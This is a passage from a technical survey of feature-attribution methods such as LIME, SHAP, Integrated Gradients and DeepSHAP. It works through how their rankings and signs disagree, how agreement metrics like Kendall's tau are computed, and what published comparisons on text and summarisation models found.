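This difference can reverse the sign of a feature's score. In another of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a model gives a sickness score of 5 to a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 to a patient with both, and 0 to a patient with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom raises the score by 5 if it is added first and lowers it by 3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, +1. If LIME halves a sample's weight for each feature that is off, each symptom gets −1/3 instead.

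Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the patient's score between the symptoms, and reported that the answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. This is evidence that people find SHAP's division natural when they can see the rule. LIME's negative sign still correctly reflects that this patient's score would rise from 2 to 5 if either symptom went away.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods in terms of three choices: how to remove features, which output to examine, and how to summarize the effect of removing them. In the worked example, LIME and KernelSHAP differ only in how they summarize the effect, and with equal weights they still give the same scores because no more than two features interact.

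*Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves that Banzhaf values are the exact solution of a linear regression with equal weights. A Banzhaf value averages what a feature adds over all combinations of the other features, while a Shapley value averages it over all orders. For a pair of interacting features, the two averages are the same, because a feature's partner is on in half of the combinations and comes first in half of the orders. If the output is 12 when three features are all on and 0 otherwise, each feature's Shapley value is 4 but its Banzhaf value is 3, because the other two features are both on in a quarter of the combinations but both come first in a third of the orders.

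Sampling also makes rankings differ. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) ran KernelSHAP and another Shapley estimator 50 times on each input to neural networks trained on tabular data. With a permitted error rate of 5%, its procedure could not verify even the top-ranked feature on more than a quarter of inputs.

Patel ran LIME and KernelSHAP repeatedly on a random forest that predicts income and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs. LIME used 5,000 altered copies and KernelSHAP used 1,500 combinations, each averaged over 40 background rows, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more stable for the same amount of computing. Patel also had to turn off KernelSHAP's default feature selection, which can set the other features' scores to exactly zero and would have created ties in the rankings.

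### GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP

Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, classes SHAP as a perturbation method, meaning one that alters the input. This is true of KernelSHAP but not of GradientSHAP. Captum's version repeats these steps and averages the results:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the input, if the user has asked for it.
2. Pick a baseline at random from a set that the user supplies.
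3. Pick a random point on the straight line between the baseline and the input.
4. Compute the gradient at that point and multiply it by the difference between the input and the baseline.

With one baseline and no noise, this is IG with random points instead of evenly spaced ones, so its expected scores in the example are 8, 4 and 3.5, which rank the features 1-2-3. KernelSHAP ranks them 1-3-2, so the two SHAP methods disagree even with the same baseline and unlimited samples.

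By default, Captum adds no noise and uses five random points. With so few points, the score for x₁ varies around its expected value of 8 with a standard deviation of about 4, and x₂ ranks first in roughly one run in four.

The SHAP library's version uses 200 samples by default and takes its baselines from a background dataset. Its documentation describes IG values as "a bit different from SHAP values" and presents averaging over baselines as a way to approximate them. Using more baselines doesn't generally remove the difference in how IG and SHAP divide interactions. According to Captum's *attribution algorithms* guide, the approximation assumes that features are independent and that the explanation model is linear between the baselines and the input.

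DeepSHAP also needs access to the inside of a neural network. It adapts DeepLIFT, the older rival of IG. For each simple component of the network, DeepSHAP computes the Shapley values of the component's inputs. It divides each value by the change in that input from its baseline, which gives a multiplier similar to a slope. It then combines the multipliers backwards from the output to the features, following the chain rule. Here is the calculation for the example:

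- The component 6x₁ − x₁² rises by 8 while x₁ rises by 4, so its multiplier is 2. The score for x₁ is 2 × 4 = 8.
- The square of x₂ rises by 1 while x₂ rises by 1, so its multiplier is 1. Multiplying the square by x₃ gives 6, and each of these two inputs gets 3 points. Their multipliers are 3/1 = 3 and 3/6 = 0.5.
- The score for x₂ is 1 × 3 × 1 = 3.
- The score for x₃ is (0.5 + 0.25) × 6 = 4.5, where the 0.25 comes from the function's last term.

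These are the exact Shapley values, but for most networks DeepSHAP gives only an approximation. For the two equivalent networks that DeepLIFT scores differently, DeepSHAP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT when it uses the same single baseline. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, so DeepSHAP is right for only one of them. With several baselines, Captum averages the DeepLIFT scores over all of them, according to its *algorithms comparison matrix*.

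TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles from the structure of the trees, as Sarpong and Commey describe. It uses neither gradients nor random sampling.

### The scores side by side

All the methods below explain the same output, 15.5, and those that need a baseline use zeros. Signs are listed in the order x₁, x₂, x₃.

| Method | x₁ = 4 | x₂ = 1 | x₃ = 6 | Order | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
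| Vanilla gradient | −2 | 12 | 1.25 | 2-1-3 | − + + |
| Gradient × input | −8 | 12 | 7.5 | 2-1-3 | − + + |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 (expected) | −2 | 12 | 2.25 | 2-3-1 | − + + |
| C-LIME, σ = 1 (expected) | −2 | 12 | 2.25 | 2-3-1 | − + + |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 1-2-3 | + + + |
| GradientSHAP, no noise (expected) | 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 1-2-3 | + + + |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 1-3-2 | + + + |
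| LIME, on/off, equal weights | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 1-3-2 | + + + |
| LIME, on/off, weight halves per feature off | 8 | 4 | 5.5 | 1-3-2 | + + + |

Vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad, IG and Shapley values rank three features in four different orders, and SmoothGrad's order is the reverse of the Shapley order. LIME produces the Shapley order when it switches features on and off, and SmoothGrad's order when it adds Gaussian noise. The sign of x₁'s score also varies by method. It is negative in the first four rows and positive in the rest.

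## How is agreement in rank and sign measured?

Two methods can pick the same top features but disagree about their order or signs, so one has to decide which of these matter before measuring agreement. To learn what matters to practitioners, Krishna and colleagues held half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists who use methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients in their daily work.

Twenty-two of the 25 data scientists almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers recruited them by emailing the explainability groups and mailing lists of three American technology and finance companies. Members of such groups probably compare methods more often than other data scientists do, so the 84% may be too high for data scientists in general.

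The interviewees described what they look at in an explanation:

- 21 (84%) rely on the set of top features, usually the top five to ten.
- 19 (76%) look at the direction of each top feature's contribution.
- 18 (72%) look carefully at the order of the top features.
- 16 (64%) look at the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary matters more than credit score.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, which use only ranks and signs because nearly all the interviewees considered raw scores incomparable.

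### The measures, worked through

Four of the measures cover only the top-k features. Each counts the features that meet a condition and divides the count by k:

- Feature agreement counts the features that are in both methods' top k.
- Rank agreement counts the features that are in both and have the same rank.
- Sign agreement counts the features that are in both and have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement counts the features that are in both and have the same rank and the same sign.

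With k = 2, the vanilla gradient's scores of (−2, 12, 1.25) and IG's scores of (8, 4, 3.5) both put x₁ and x₂ in the top two, so feature agreement is 2/2 = 1. The gradient ranks x₂ first and IG ranks x₁ first. Neither feature has the same rank under both methods, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 0. Of the two features, only x₂ has the same sign under both methods, so sign agreement is 1/2 = 0.5.

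The two remaining measures apply to any set of features that the user cares about, though researchers often include all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. The coefficient is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In the example the differences are 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. The gradient and IG order x₁ and x₂ differently but both place x₃ last, so they agree on two pairs out of three. For a user interested only in x₁ and x₂, pairwise agreement is 0.

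Other researchers use Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For the gradient and IG, tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise agreement minus 1, so it gives the same information on a different scale.

Tau and Spearman's coefficient can differ because Spearman's coefficient squares the differences in rank. If one method swaps the first and second of five features and also the third and fourth, while another moves the third feature to the top, each reverses two of the ten pairs, so tau is 0.6 for both. Spearman's coefficient is 0.8 for the two swaps but 0.7 for the single move. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses tau for individual explanations, because it is more sensitive to local swaps, and Spearman's coefficient for overall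 trends.

Rank agreement is strict. If the last of five features moves to the top and the other four keep their order, every rank changes and rank agreement at k = 5 drops to 0. The interviewees preferred this strict definition, but Krishna and colleagues also tried a less strict measure, weighted rank agreement. Each feature in both top-k lists contributes 1 − d/k, where d is the difference between its two ranks. The same move gives a weighted rank agreement of 0.68.

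Here are the values for three pairs of methods from the worked example. The first five rows use k = 2, and the rest use all three features.

| Measure | Vanilla gradient and IG | IG and Shapley values | SmoothGrad and Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sign agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
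| Weighted rank agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spearman's coefficient | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1 |

IG and Shapley values give very similar scores, while SmoothGrad and Shapley values give opposite orders, but all five top-k measures have the same value for both pairs. SmoothGrad and Shapley values both rank x₃ second, and one shared feature at the same rank is enough for a value of 0.5. The measures over all features distinguish these two pairs, but they don't distinguish the IG–Shapley pair from the gradient–IG pair, which disagrees about the top feature and a sign.

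### What random rankings would score

An agreement of 0.7 may be no better than chance. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 for the COMPAS dataset, which has seven features describing criminal defendants. If two methods ranked those features at random, independently of each other, their top fives would have 5/7 of their features in common on average, an agreement of about 0.71.

A feature in one method's top five would then have a 5/7 chance of being in the other's, so the expected feature agreement is 0.71. Feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, because each method leaves out only two features and the two lists must share at least three. The feature at a given rank in one method has a 1/7 chance of having the same rank in the other, so the expected rank agreement is 0.14. If the signs are also random, an average of half the matching features also match in sign, so the expected sign agreement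 is 0.36 and the expected signed rank agreement is 0.07. For weighted rank agreement, two random ranks from 1 to 5 differ by 1.6 on average, so the expected value is 5/7 × (1 − 1.6/5) = 0.49.

If two rankings are random, each pair of features has an even chance of being in the same order in both, so the expected pairwise agreement is 0.5 and both correlation coefficients average 0. A correlation near 0 therefore doesn't mean that two methods contradict each other. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that the expected Spearman coefficient is also 0 if one method's ranks are just noise.

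Krishna and colleagues call disagreement non-trivial if rank correlation is below 0.50 or any of their five other measures is below 0.75. The last column below shows where each threshold falls on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Measure (7 features, k = 5) | Random rankings | Threshold | Position between chance and perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
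| Rank agreement | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Sign agreement | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The same 0.75 threshold is easy to meet for feature agreement but hard to meet for rank agreement. Random rankings share at least four of their top five features 52% of the time, for a feature agreement of at least 0.8. But two methods that differ only in the order of their first two features have a rank agreement of 0.6, which counts as non-trivial disagreement. The thresholds for pairwise agreement and rank correlation are equally far from chance.

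The position in the last column has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between human raters. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses alpha to measure how consistently a quality test ranks attribution methods across images.

The agreement expected by chance depends on the dataset. With d features, random rankings have an expected feature agreement of k/d and rank agreement of 1/d. The German Credit dataset, which Krishna and colleagues also used, has 20 features, so at k = 5 these values are 0.25 and 0.05. For their news texts they used k = 11, about a quarter of the average length, which gives about 0.25 and 0.02. Rank agreement would therefore tend to be lower for text than for COMPAS even if the methods were no worse at finding the important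 features.

The chance levels for signs also assume that positive and negative scores are equally common. If each method independently gave 80% of features a positive score, two random signs would match 68% of the time instead of 50%, and the chance level for sign agreement on COMPAS would rise from 0.36 to 0.49.

Two runs of the same method should give nearly the same ranking, so random rankings are a low standard for comparison. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compare repeated SHAP runs with a stricter reference, two lightly shuffled copies of one ranking. In their model, each additional reversed pair multiplies the probability of an order by a constant, which they set between 0.3 and 0.5.

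### Unimportant features

Agreement measures computed over all features weight the bottom of a ranking as heavily as the top. Neely, Schouten and colleagues computed Kendall's tau over every token of a text in *Order in the Court* (2021). They point out that a few strongly positive or negative words usually determine the sentiment of a review, and that human annotators may not know how to rank the rest.

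Disagreement about unimportant tokens can lower tau a lot. Suppose two methods put the same four tokens of a 40-token review at the top, in the same order, and each ranks the other 36 at random. Of the 780 pairs of tokens, 630 involve only unimportant tokens. About half of those 630 will be in opposite orders and cancel out the other half, so the expected tau is 150/780 = 0.19, even though the methods agree completely on the top four.

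Several studies therefore focus on the top of the list. *Time to Focus* (2022), which compares attribution methods on time series, measures overlap only among the most important 10% of features. It uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features the two lists share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Jaccard values are not interchangeable with feature agreement. If two top-five lists share four features, the Jaccard index is 4/6 = 0.67, while feature agreement is 4/5 = 0.8.

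Hwang and colleagues also use rank-biased overlap. It averages the share of features that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, with more weight on the shorter lists. With their settings, the value is 0.67 for the vanilla gradient and IG, 0.56 for SmoothGrad and Shapley values, and 0.89 for IG and Shapley values, which agree on the top feature. The value stays above 0 even when one ranking is the reverse of the other, because the full lists always contain the same features.

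Another option is to weight features by the size of their scores, as *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) does in its versions of Kendall's and Spearman's measures.

Krishna and colleagues tried restricting rank correlation and pairwise agreement to features in either method's top k. This removes the unimportant features, but it also lowers the chance level. If two top-five lists have nothing in common, the combined list has ten features and 45 pairs. The two methods must order the 25 pairs with one feature from each list differently, so pairwise agreement can't exceed 0.44 even if they agree on the other 20.

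### Near-ties and exact ties

A ranking doesn't show how far apart two scores are. In the worked example, IG and Shapley values differ by only 1 point out of 15.5 on x₂ and on x₃, which is enough to lower Spearman's coefficient to 0.5. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example, in which the raw scores in two explanations have a correlation of 1, to within computer precision, but their ranks are very different.

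Hwang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they ran KernelSHAP repeatedly on a credit-scoring dataset. The distance between two runs' scores exceeded its reference threshold in about 0% of comparisons. The distance between their sets of top three features exceeded its threshold in 10% to 65% of comparisons for most ways of choosing the background rows, depending on the model. They suggest that many features had scores of similar size, so a small change could reorder them.

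The contrast is also due to a generous distance threshold. With the paper's settings for this dataset, the threshold is about 0.125, while the absolute scores in an explanation typically add up to about 0.4, so runs could differ considerably and still stay below it. But the changes in the top three are a problem for anyone who reads only the top of the list.

Ranking requires a convention for exact ties, such as those among features that LIME leaves out. Schwarzschild and colleagues give tied features the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) does the same for features outside the top k. If LIME selects ten of 20 features, the other ten would each get rank 15.5. Hwang and colleagues instead leave tied features in whatever order the sorting software returns.

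*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) uses the simple form of tau, which counts a tied pair as neither agreement nor disagreement but still includes it in the total number of pairs. Two identical LIME explanations with ten of 20 features at zero would then have a tau of 145/190 = 0.76. Tau-b corrects for ties and would give 1. *MCIR* (2026) uses tau-b to compare full rankings.

The formula for pairwise agreement in Krishna and colleagues has a different problem with ties. For each pair of features, it compares the two methods on whether the feature listed earlier in the dataset is more important, and a tie counts as "no". If one method ties the two features and the other doesn't, whether the methods count as agreeing depends on which feature is listed first.

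### What sign agreement leaves out

Sign agreement falls when two methods have different features in their top-k lists, and also when they give a shared feature opposite signs. In the table for the worked example, it is 0.5 for all three pairs of methods. The vanilla gradient and IG share both of their top two features but give one of them opposite signs. IG and Shapley values share only one of their top two features and give it the same sign. Dividing sign agreement by feature agreement removes the effect of different top-k lists, and gives 0.5 for the gradient and IG but 1 for IG and Shapley values.

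Even this ratio covers only features in both lists. SmoothGrad and Shapley values give x₁ opposite signs, but their ratio is also 1 because x₁ is not in SmoothGrad's top two. To find every sign conflict, the user has to compare the signs of all the features.

The rank measures order features by absolute size, so they ignore sign. Schwarzschild and colleagues show two explanations with a rank correlation of 1 whose raw scores have a correlation of −0.83. Reporting only rank correlation could therefore hide cases where two methods agree on which features matter but disagree about the direction of their effects.

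Sign agreement has no meaning for methods whose scores can't be negative. Two examples are the norm of a word's gradient and the attention weight, a number inside many language models that Neely and colleagues compare with attribution scores. Software will still compute a result, because it treats every non-zero score as positive. Between two such methods, sign agreement equals feature agreement if no top score is zero. The same error can affect a method that does have signs. Captum takes the absolute value of the vanilla gradient by default, which raises the gradient's sign agreement with IG from 0.5 to 1.

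### Averages over many predictions

Studies usually measure agreement for each prediction and report the average. An average rank correlation of 0.5 could mean that two methods agree moderately well on every loan applicant, or that they rank the features identically for three quarters of the applicants and in reverse order for the rest.

An average can be precise even when agreement varies widely between individual predictions. The averages that Krishna and colleagues report for a neural network on COMPAS have standard errors of at most 0.01, yet 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Someone who wants to explain one defendant's score needs the agreement for that prediction, which the average doesn't provide.

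## What have comparisons of the methods found?

Researchers who compared attribution methods on the same predictions found that they often disagree, and that the pairs that agree best usually have nearly the same formula. But their results conflict on whether gradient methods agree more with one another than LIME and SHAP do. Most of the evidence comes from text, and the most detailed results come from a single research group.

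### Five text tasks and two networks

Neely and colleagues compared LIME, IG, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP on five text-classification tasks. In two, IMDb and SST-2, the network predicts whether a film review is positive or negative. The other three tasks have two texts as input. In MNLI and SNLI, the network predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and in Quora, whether two questions are duplicates.

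Neely and colleagues trained two kinds of network on each task: a BiLSTM, which processes a text one token at a time in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. Each layer of a transformer combines information from all the tokens at once, and attention weights set how much each token contributes. They trained each network three times from different random starting points. They then explained the predictions for 500 random test inputs per task and used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings of all the tokens.

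The mean tau was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. If there are no ties, two methods on average agree on the order of about 71% of token pairs for the BiLSTM and about 55% for DistilBERT, compared with 50% for random rankings. Both means exclude the pairs IG and GradientSHAP, and DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, because the SHAP method in each pair builds on the other method.

The table shows the published results for each of seven pairs of methods, averaged over the five tasks. The lowest and highest values for a single task are in brackets.

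| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| IG and GradientSHAP | 0.82 (0.65 to 0.97) | 0.48 (0.39 to 0.55) |
| DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP | 0.71 (0.58 to 0.87) | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.60) |
| IG and DeepLIFT | 0.53 (0.25 to 0.87) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.22) |
| GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP | 0.47 (0.22 to 0.81) | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.18) |
| LIME and IG | 0.39 (0.21 to 0.65) | 0.17 (0.11 to 0.29) |
| LIME and GradientSHAP | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.65) | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.24) |
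| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.59) | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

Agreement between IG and DeepLIFT on SST-2 falls from 0.87 on the BiLSTM to 0.05 on DistilBERT, the largest drop between the two networks. Neither method uses random sampling, so sampling noise can't explain the drop. Poorer task performance doesn't explain it either, since DistilBERT was more accurate than the BiLSTM on all five tasks, by 11 percentage points on MNLI and about 2 on SST-2.

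Comparing DistilBERT with the BiLSTM can't show which property of DistilBERT lowers agreement, because the two networks differ in several ways. DistilBERT has more layers and combines tokens differently. The whole network was also pretrained on a large body of text, whereas only the BiLSTM's word vectors were. DistilBERT dates from 2019 and is much smaller than current language models, so these results don't show whether agreement keeps falling as models grow.

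### Related formulas agree best

The two pairs of methods with the highest tau are IG with GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, on all five tasks and for both networks. IG and GradientSHAP rank first on every task for the BiLSTM and on the two sentiment tasks for DistilBERT. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP rank first on the other three tasks for DistilBERT.

Even so, their agreement for DistilBERT is surprisingly low. With the same single baseline and no added noise, the two methods in each pair should match apart from GradientSHAP's sampling error. Instead, their agreement is 0.52 and 0.48, so the methods in each pair order about a quarter of token pairs differently. Either the methods used different baselines or the sampling error was large. Changing the settings of essentially one method can therefore reorder many of DistilBERT's tokens, and some of the disagreement between less similar methods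 may have the same cause.

Methods that share a formula are more likely to agree than methods that share a name. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP both estimate Shapley values, but their mean tau for DistilBERT is only 0.09, compared with 0.17 for LIME and IG, which have different names and come from different families.

That comparison also suggests that the methods don't divide neatly into two families. Of the five, only LIME treats the network as a black box, yet IG doesn't always agree more with DeepLIFT than with LIME. For the BiLSTM, it does on four of the five tasks. For DistilBERT, it does on only two, and on SST-2 its tau is 0.29 with LIME but 0.05 with DeepLIFT.

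### Does the task matter?

For the BiLSTM, the methods agree much more when the input is a single text. These are the means for each task, again without the two closely related pairs:

| Task | Input | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | one review | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 | one sentence | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| MNLI | two sentences | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Quora | two questions | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| SNLI | two sentences | 0.22 | 0.10 |

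DistilBERT doesn't follow this pattern. Its highest mean agreement is on MNLI, whose inputs are pairs of sentences, so an easy task doesn't guarantee agreement. Text length isn't a good predictor either, since for the BiLSTM the methods agree as well on IMDb reviews as on the much shorter SST-2 sentences.

Neely and colleagues compared these methods with attention weights, which some researchers read as explanations. For DistilBERT, they combined the weights across layers into one score per token. These scores had a mean tau of 0.17 with the five attribution methods, which is low but higher than the 0.11 those methods had among themselves. For the BiLSTM, attention had a mean tau of 0.18 with the other methods, far below the 0.43 they had among themselves. A test on DistilBERT alone would have suggested that attention disagrees with the other methods about as much as they disagree with each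 other.

### Heatmaps that look alike

Attribution methods can have a low tau even when their heatmaps look similar. A follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), shows heatmaps for two of DistilBERT's predictions that colour each token by its score. For a sentence from SST-2, the methods highlight roughly the same words, and all but IG give "technically" a high score, but the average tau across all the methods is 0.01.

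In the second example, from MNLI, the methods highlight visibly different tokens, but the average tau is slightly higher than in the first, at 0.05. A reader who looks only at the brightest words would therefore think the methods agree more in the first example. The disagreement there is mostly about tokens that hardly anyone would look at.

Two chosen sentences can't show how often this happens, and there is reason to doubt that it explains most of the low values. Neely and colleagues report similar results with Spearman's and Pearson's correlations. If they computed Pearson's correlation from the scores themselves, it depends mainly on the tokens with large scores, so reordering a long tail of tokens with scores near zero would barely change it.

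They also mention that Feldhus and colleagues partially reproduced one of the experiments while building a software package for explaining language models, and reached a similar conclusion.

### Only the top tokens

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) address what happens at the top of the list more directly in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*. They also used DistilBERT, and trained it on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the words that justify each label. The inputs have 21 tokens on average, and people marked about four.

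Their six methods were LIME, Partition SHAP, the vanilla gradient, gradient × input and two versions of IG. Partition SHAP is a SHAP estimator that switches tokens on and off in groups.

To compare the methods' top-k tokens, they first compute each token's relevance, which is the share of methods that have it in their top k. The measure is then:

agreement@k = sum of all relevances / number of tokens that at least one method selected

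Suppose two methods each select four tokens and have two in common. The two shared tokens each have a relevance of 1 and the other four each have 0.5, so the sum is 4. Dividing by the six tokens that appear in at least one list gives an agreement of 4/6 = 0.67.

If the two lists shared no tokens, all eight tokens would have a relevance of 0.5, and the agreement would still be 0.5. For two methods, the measure always equals the average of 1 and the Jaccard index. Its values therefore look high next to feature agreement, which would be 0.5 in the earlier example and 0 in this one.

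Kamp and colleagues found that LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most, particularly for small k. All pairs that included IG or gradient × input agreed least, and the remaining pairs were in between. Krishna and colleagues had reported the opposite, that gradient methods agreed more with one another than methods that alter the input did.

Kamp and colleagues used IG both with and without multiplying by the input, and they seem to call the version without the multiplication "Integrated Gradient". If so, the usual form of IG, which includes the multiplication, belongs to the middle group with the vanilla gradient, and the contrast is a little less sharp. The result for LIME and Partition SHAP is the same either way.

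The two studies also differ in the network, the SHAP estimator, the measure and the number of top tokens (k), which was 11 for Krishna and colleagues. In Kamp and colleagues' results, larger values of k raise agreement for the pairs in the lower two groups, so the lead of LIME and Partition SHAP shrinks. The choice of k could therefore explain part of the conflict, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show how much.

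### A different k for each input

A drawback of using a fixed k is that the cutoff doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. If the fifth and sixth tokens have nearly equal scores, a top-five list includes one and leaves out the other. If only two tokens have high scores, the list still includes three others that hardly matter.

Kamp and colleagues instead choose k separately for every method and input. They go through the scores in sentence order and look for peaks. A token is a peak if its score is higher than those of both its neighbours and also above the average for the sentence. Here is an invented example:

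| Two | girls | laugh | near | a | broken | fountain | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The average score is 0.215, and the peaks are "girls" and "fountain", so k is 2. A fixed k of 2 would select the two highest-scoring tokens, "fountain" and "broken". The procedure leaves out "broken" because its neighbour scores higher. It assumes that neighbouring tokens with high scores belong to the same signal, so it changes which tokens count as important as well as how many.

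Kamp and colleagues reported that, on e-SNLI, Partition SHAP had an average of 4.5 peaks per input and IG had 7.3. When they used these lists of peaks, IG and gradient × input agreed more with the other methods, and LIME, Partition SHAP and the vanilla gradient lost their advantage.

The gains were small, however:

| Gain over a fixed k of | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
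| IG | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Above 5, there was no gain. Kamp and colleagues describe these figures as summed over pairs of methods, so the gain for a single pair may be even smaller.

Longer lists also overlap more by chance. If two methods each picked four of 21 tokens at random, their agreement would be about 0.55. If one picked 4.5 and the other 7.3, as Partition SHAP and IG did on average, it would be about 0.58. That increase of about 0.02 is larger than IG's gain over a fixed k of 4, so the higher agreement may come mostly from the longer lists. Letting k vary is still a sensible way to avoid arbitrary cut-offs.

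### LIME and KernelSHAP on a fact-checker

Methods that alter the input, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, do not always agree well on other text models. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, a bachelor's thesis by Simons (2023), found almost no agreement between the two methods' rankings on ExPred, a fact-checking model. ExPred selects the parts of a passage that matter, then uses only those parts to predict whether the passage supports or refutes a claim.

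For 100 claims from the test set, Kendall's tau was 0.05 for LIME and KernelSHAP, 0.04 for LIME and IG, and 0.02 for KernelSHAP and IG. For 100 claims from the training set, all three values were below 0.03. None was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence against Kamp and colleagues' result. LIME and KernelSHAP used only 300 altered copies per explanation, while ExPred accepts up to 512 tokens. A linear regression can't determine 400 coefficients from 300 outputs without further assumptions, so many of the scores for a long passage could be mostly noise. Simons also suspected that 300 was too few. In a small user survey from the same thesis, people ranked LIME and KernelSHAP higher for short passages, which fits that suspicion.

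IG may also have explained a different function from LIME and KernelSHAP. Simons applied IG only to ExPred's second stage, using the selected parts of the passage as input. The thesis describes no such restriction for LIME and KernelSHAP. If those two methods explained both stages together, there would be little reason to expect their rankings to match IG's.

### News summaries

The studies so far explain models that output a single label. *Explainable News Summarization* (Aswani and Shetty, 2024) examined models that write summaries. It applied the transformers BART to 500 BBC articles from the XSum dataset and PEGASUS to 500 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. It used LIME, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT and attention, but not IG. It combined the token scores into one score per sentence, so the ranked features were whole sentences.

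These are the rank measures they report for all the sentences of an article:

| Dataset and pair | Pairwise rank agreement | Spearman's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| XSum: attention and DeepLIFT | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| XSum: attention and LIME | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| CNN/Daily Mail: attention and GradientSHAP | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| CNN/Daily Mail: attention and DeepLIFT | 0.64 | 0.38 |

A pairwise agreement of 0.54 is barely better than chance. LIME also correlated weakly with GradientSHAP, at 0.15 on XSum and 0.17 on CNN/Daily Mail. Aswani and Shetty conclude that LIME consistently differs from the other methods.

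In Neely and colleagues' results, attention also agrees more with DeepLIFT than with LIME on average, for both networks. But LIME isn't always the outlier. For DistilBERT, LIME agrees with IG more than DeepLIFT does, and Kamp and colleagues found that LIME was in the pair of methods that agreed most. Whether LIME is the outlier depends partly on which other methods a study includes. Aswani and Shetty included no other method that alters the input, so they didn't compare LIME with any closely related method.

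The methods agreed more on which sentences were in the top group than on each sentence's exact rank. On XSum, attention and DeepLIFT shared 75% of their top 11 sentences, but their rank agreement was only about 0.2 for the top two sentences and fell as more sentences were included. On CNN/Daily Mail, they shared 60% of their top 11. Aswani and Shetty attribute the generally lower agreement on that dataset to its longer articles and summaries.

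Part of the fall in overlap arises because two random lists share fewer sentences when articles are longer. XSum articles average about 431 words and CNN/Daily Mail articles about 760, or about 22 and 38 sentences at 20 words per sentence. Two random top-11 lists would then share about 51% of their sentences on XSum and 29% on CNN/Daily Mail. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect overlap, the observed 75% and 60% become roughly 0.49 and 0.44, which are much closer together.

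Spearman's coefficient, whose chance level doesn't depend on length, also fell for this pair, from 0.64 to 0.38. So the two methods did agree less about the full order on CNN/Daily Mail. But length may not be the reason, because the models also differed between the two datasets.

### Images and sleep recordings

Two recent studies tested many methods on images, but for purposes other than measuring agreement. *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, a 2026 conference paper by Xu, Anguita and colleagues, applied ten methods, including the vanilla gradient, gradient × input, IG and GradientSHAP, to ordinary photographs and medical images. It tested whether a combination of rankings works better than the best single one, and gives no agreement figures for pairs of methods.

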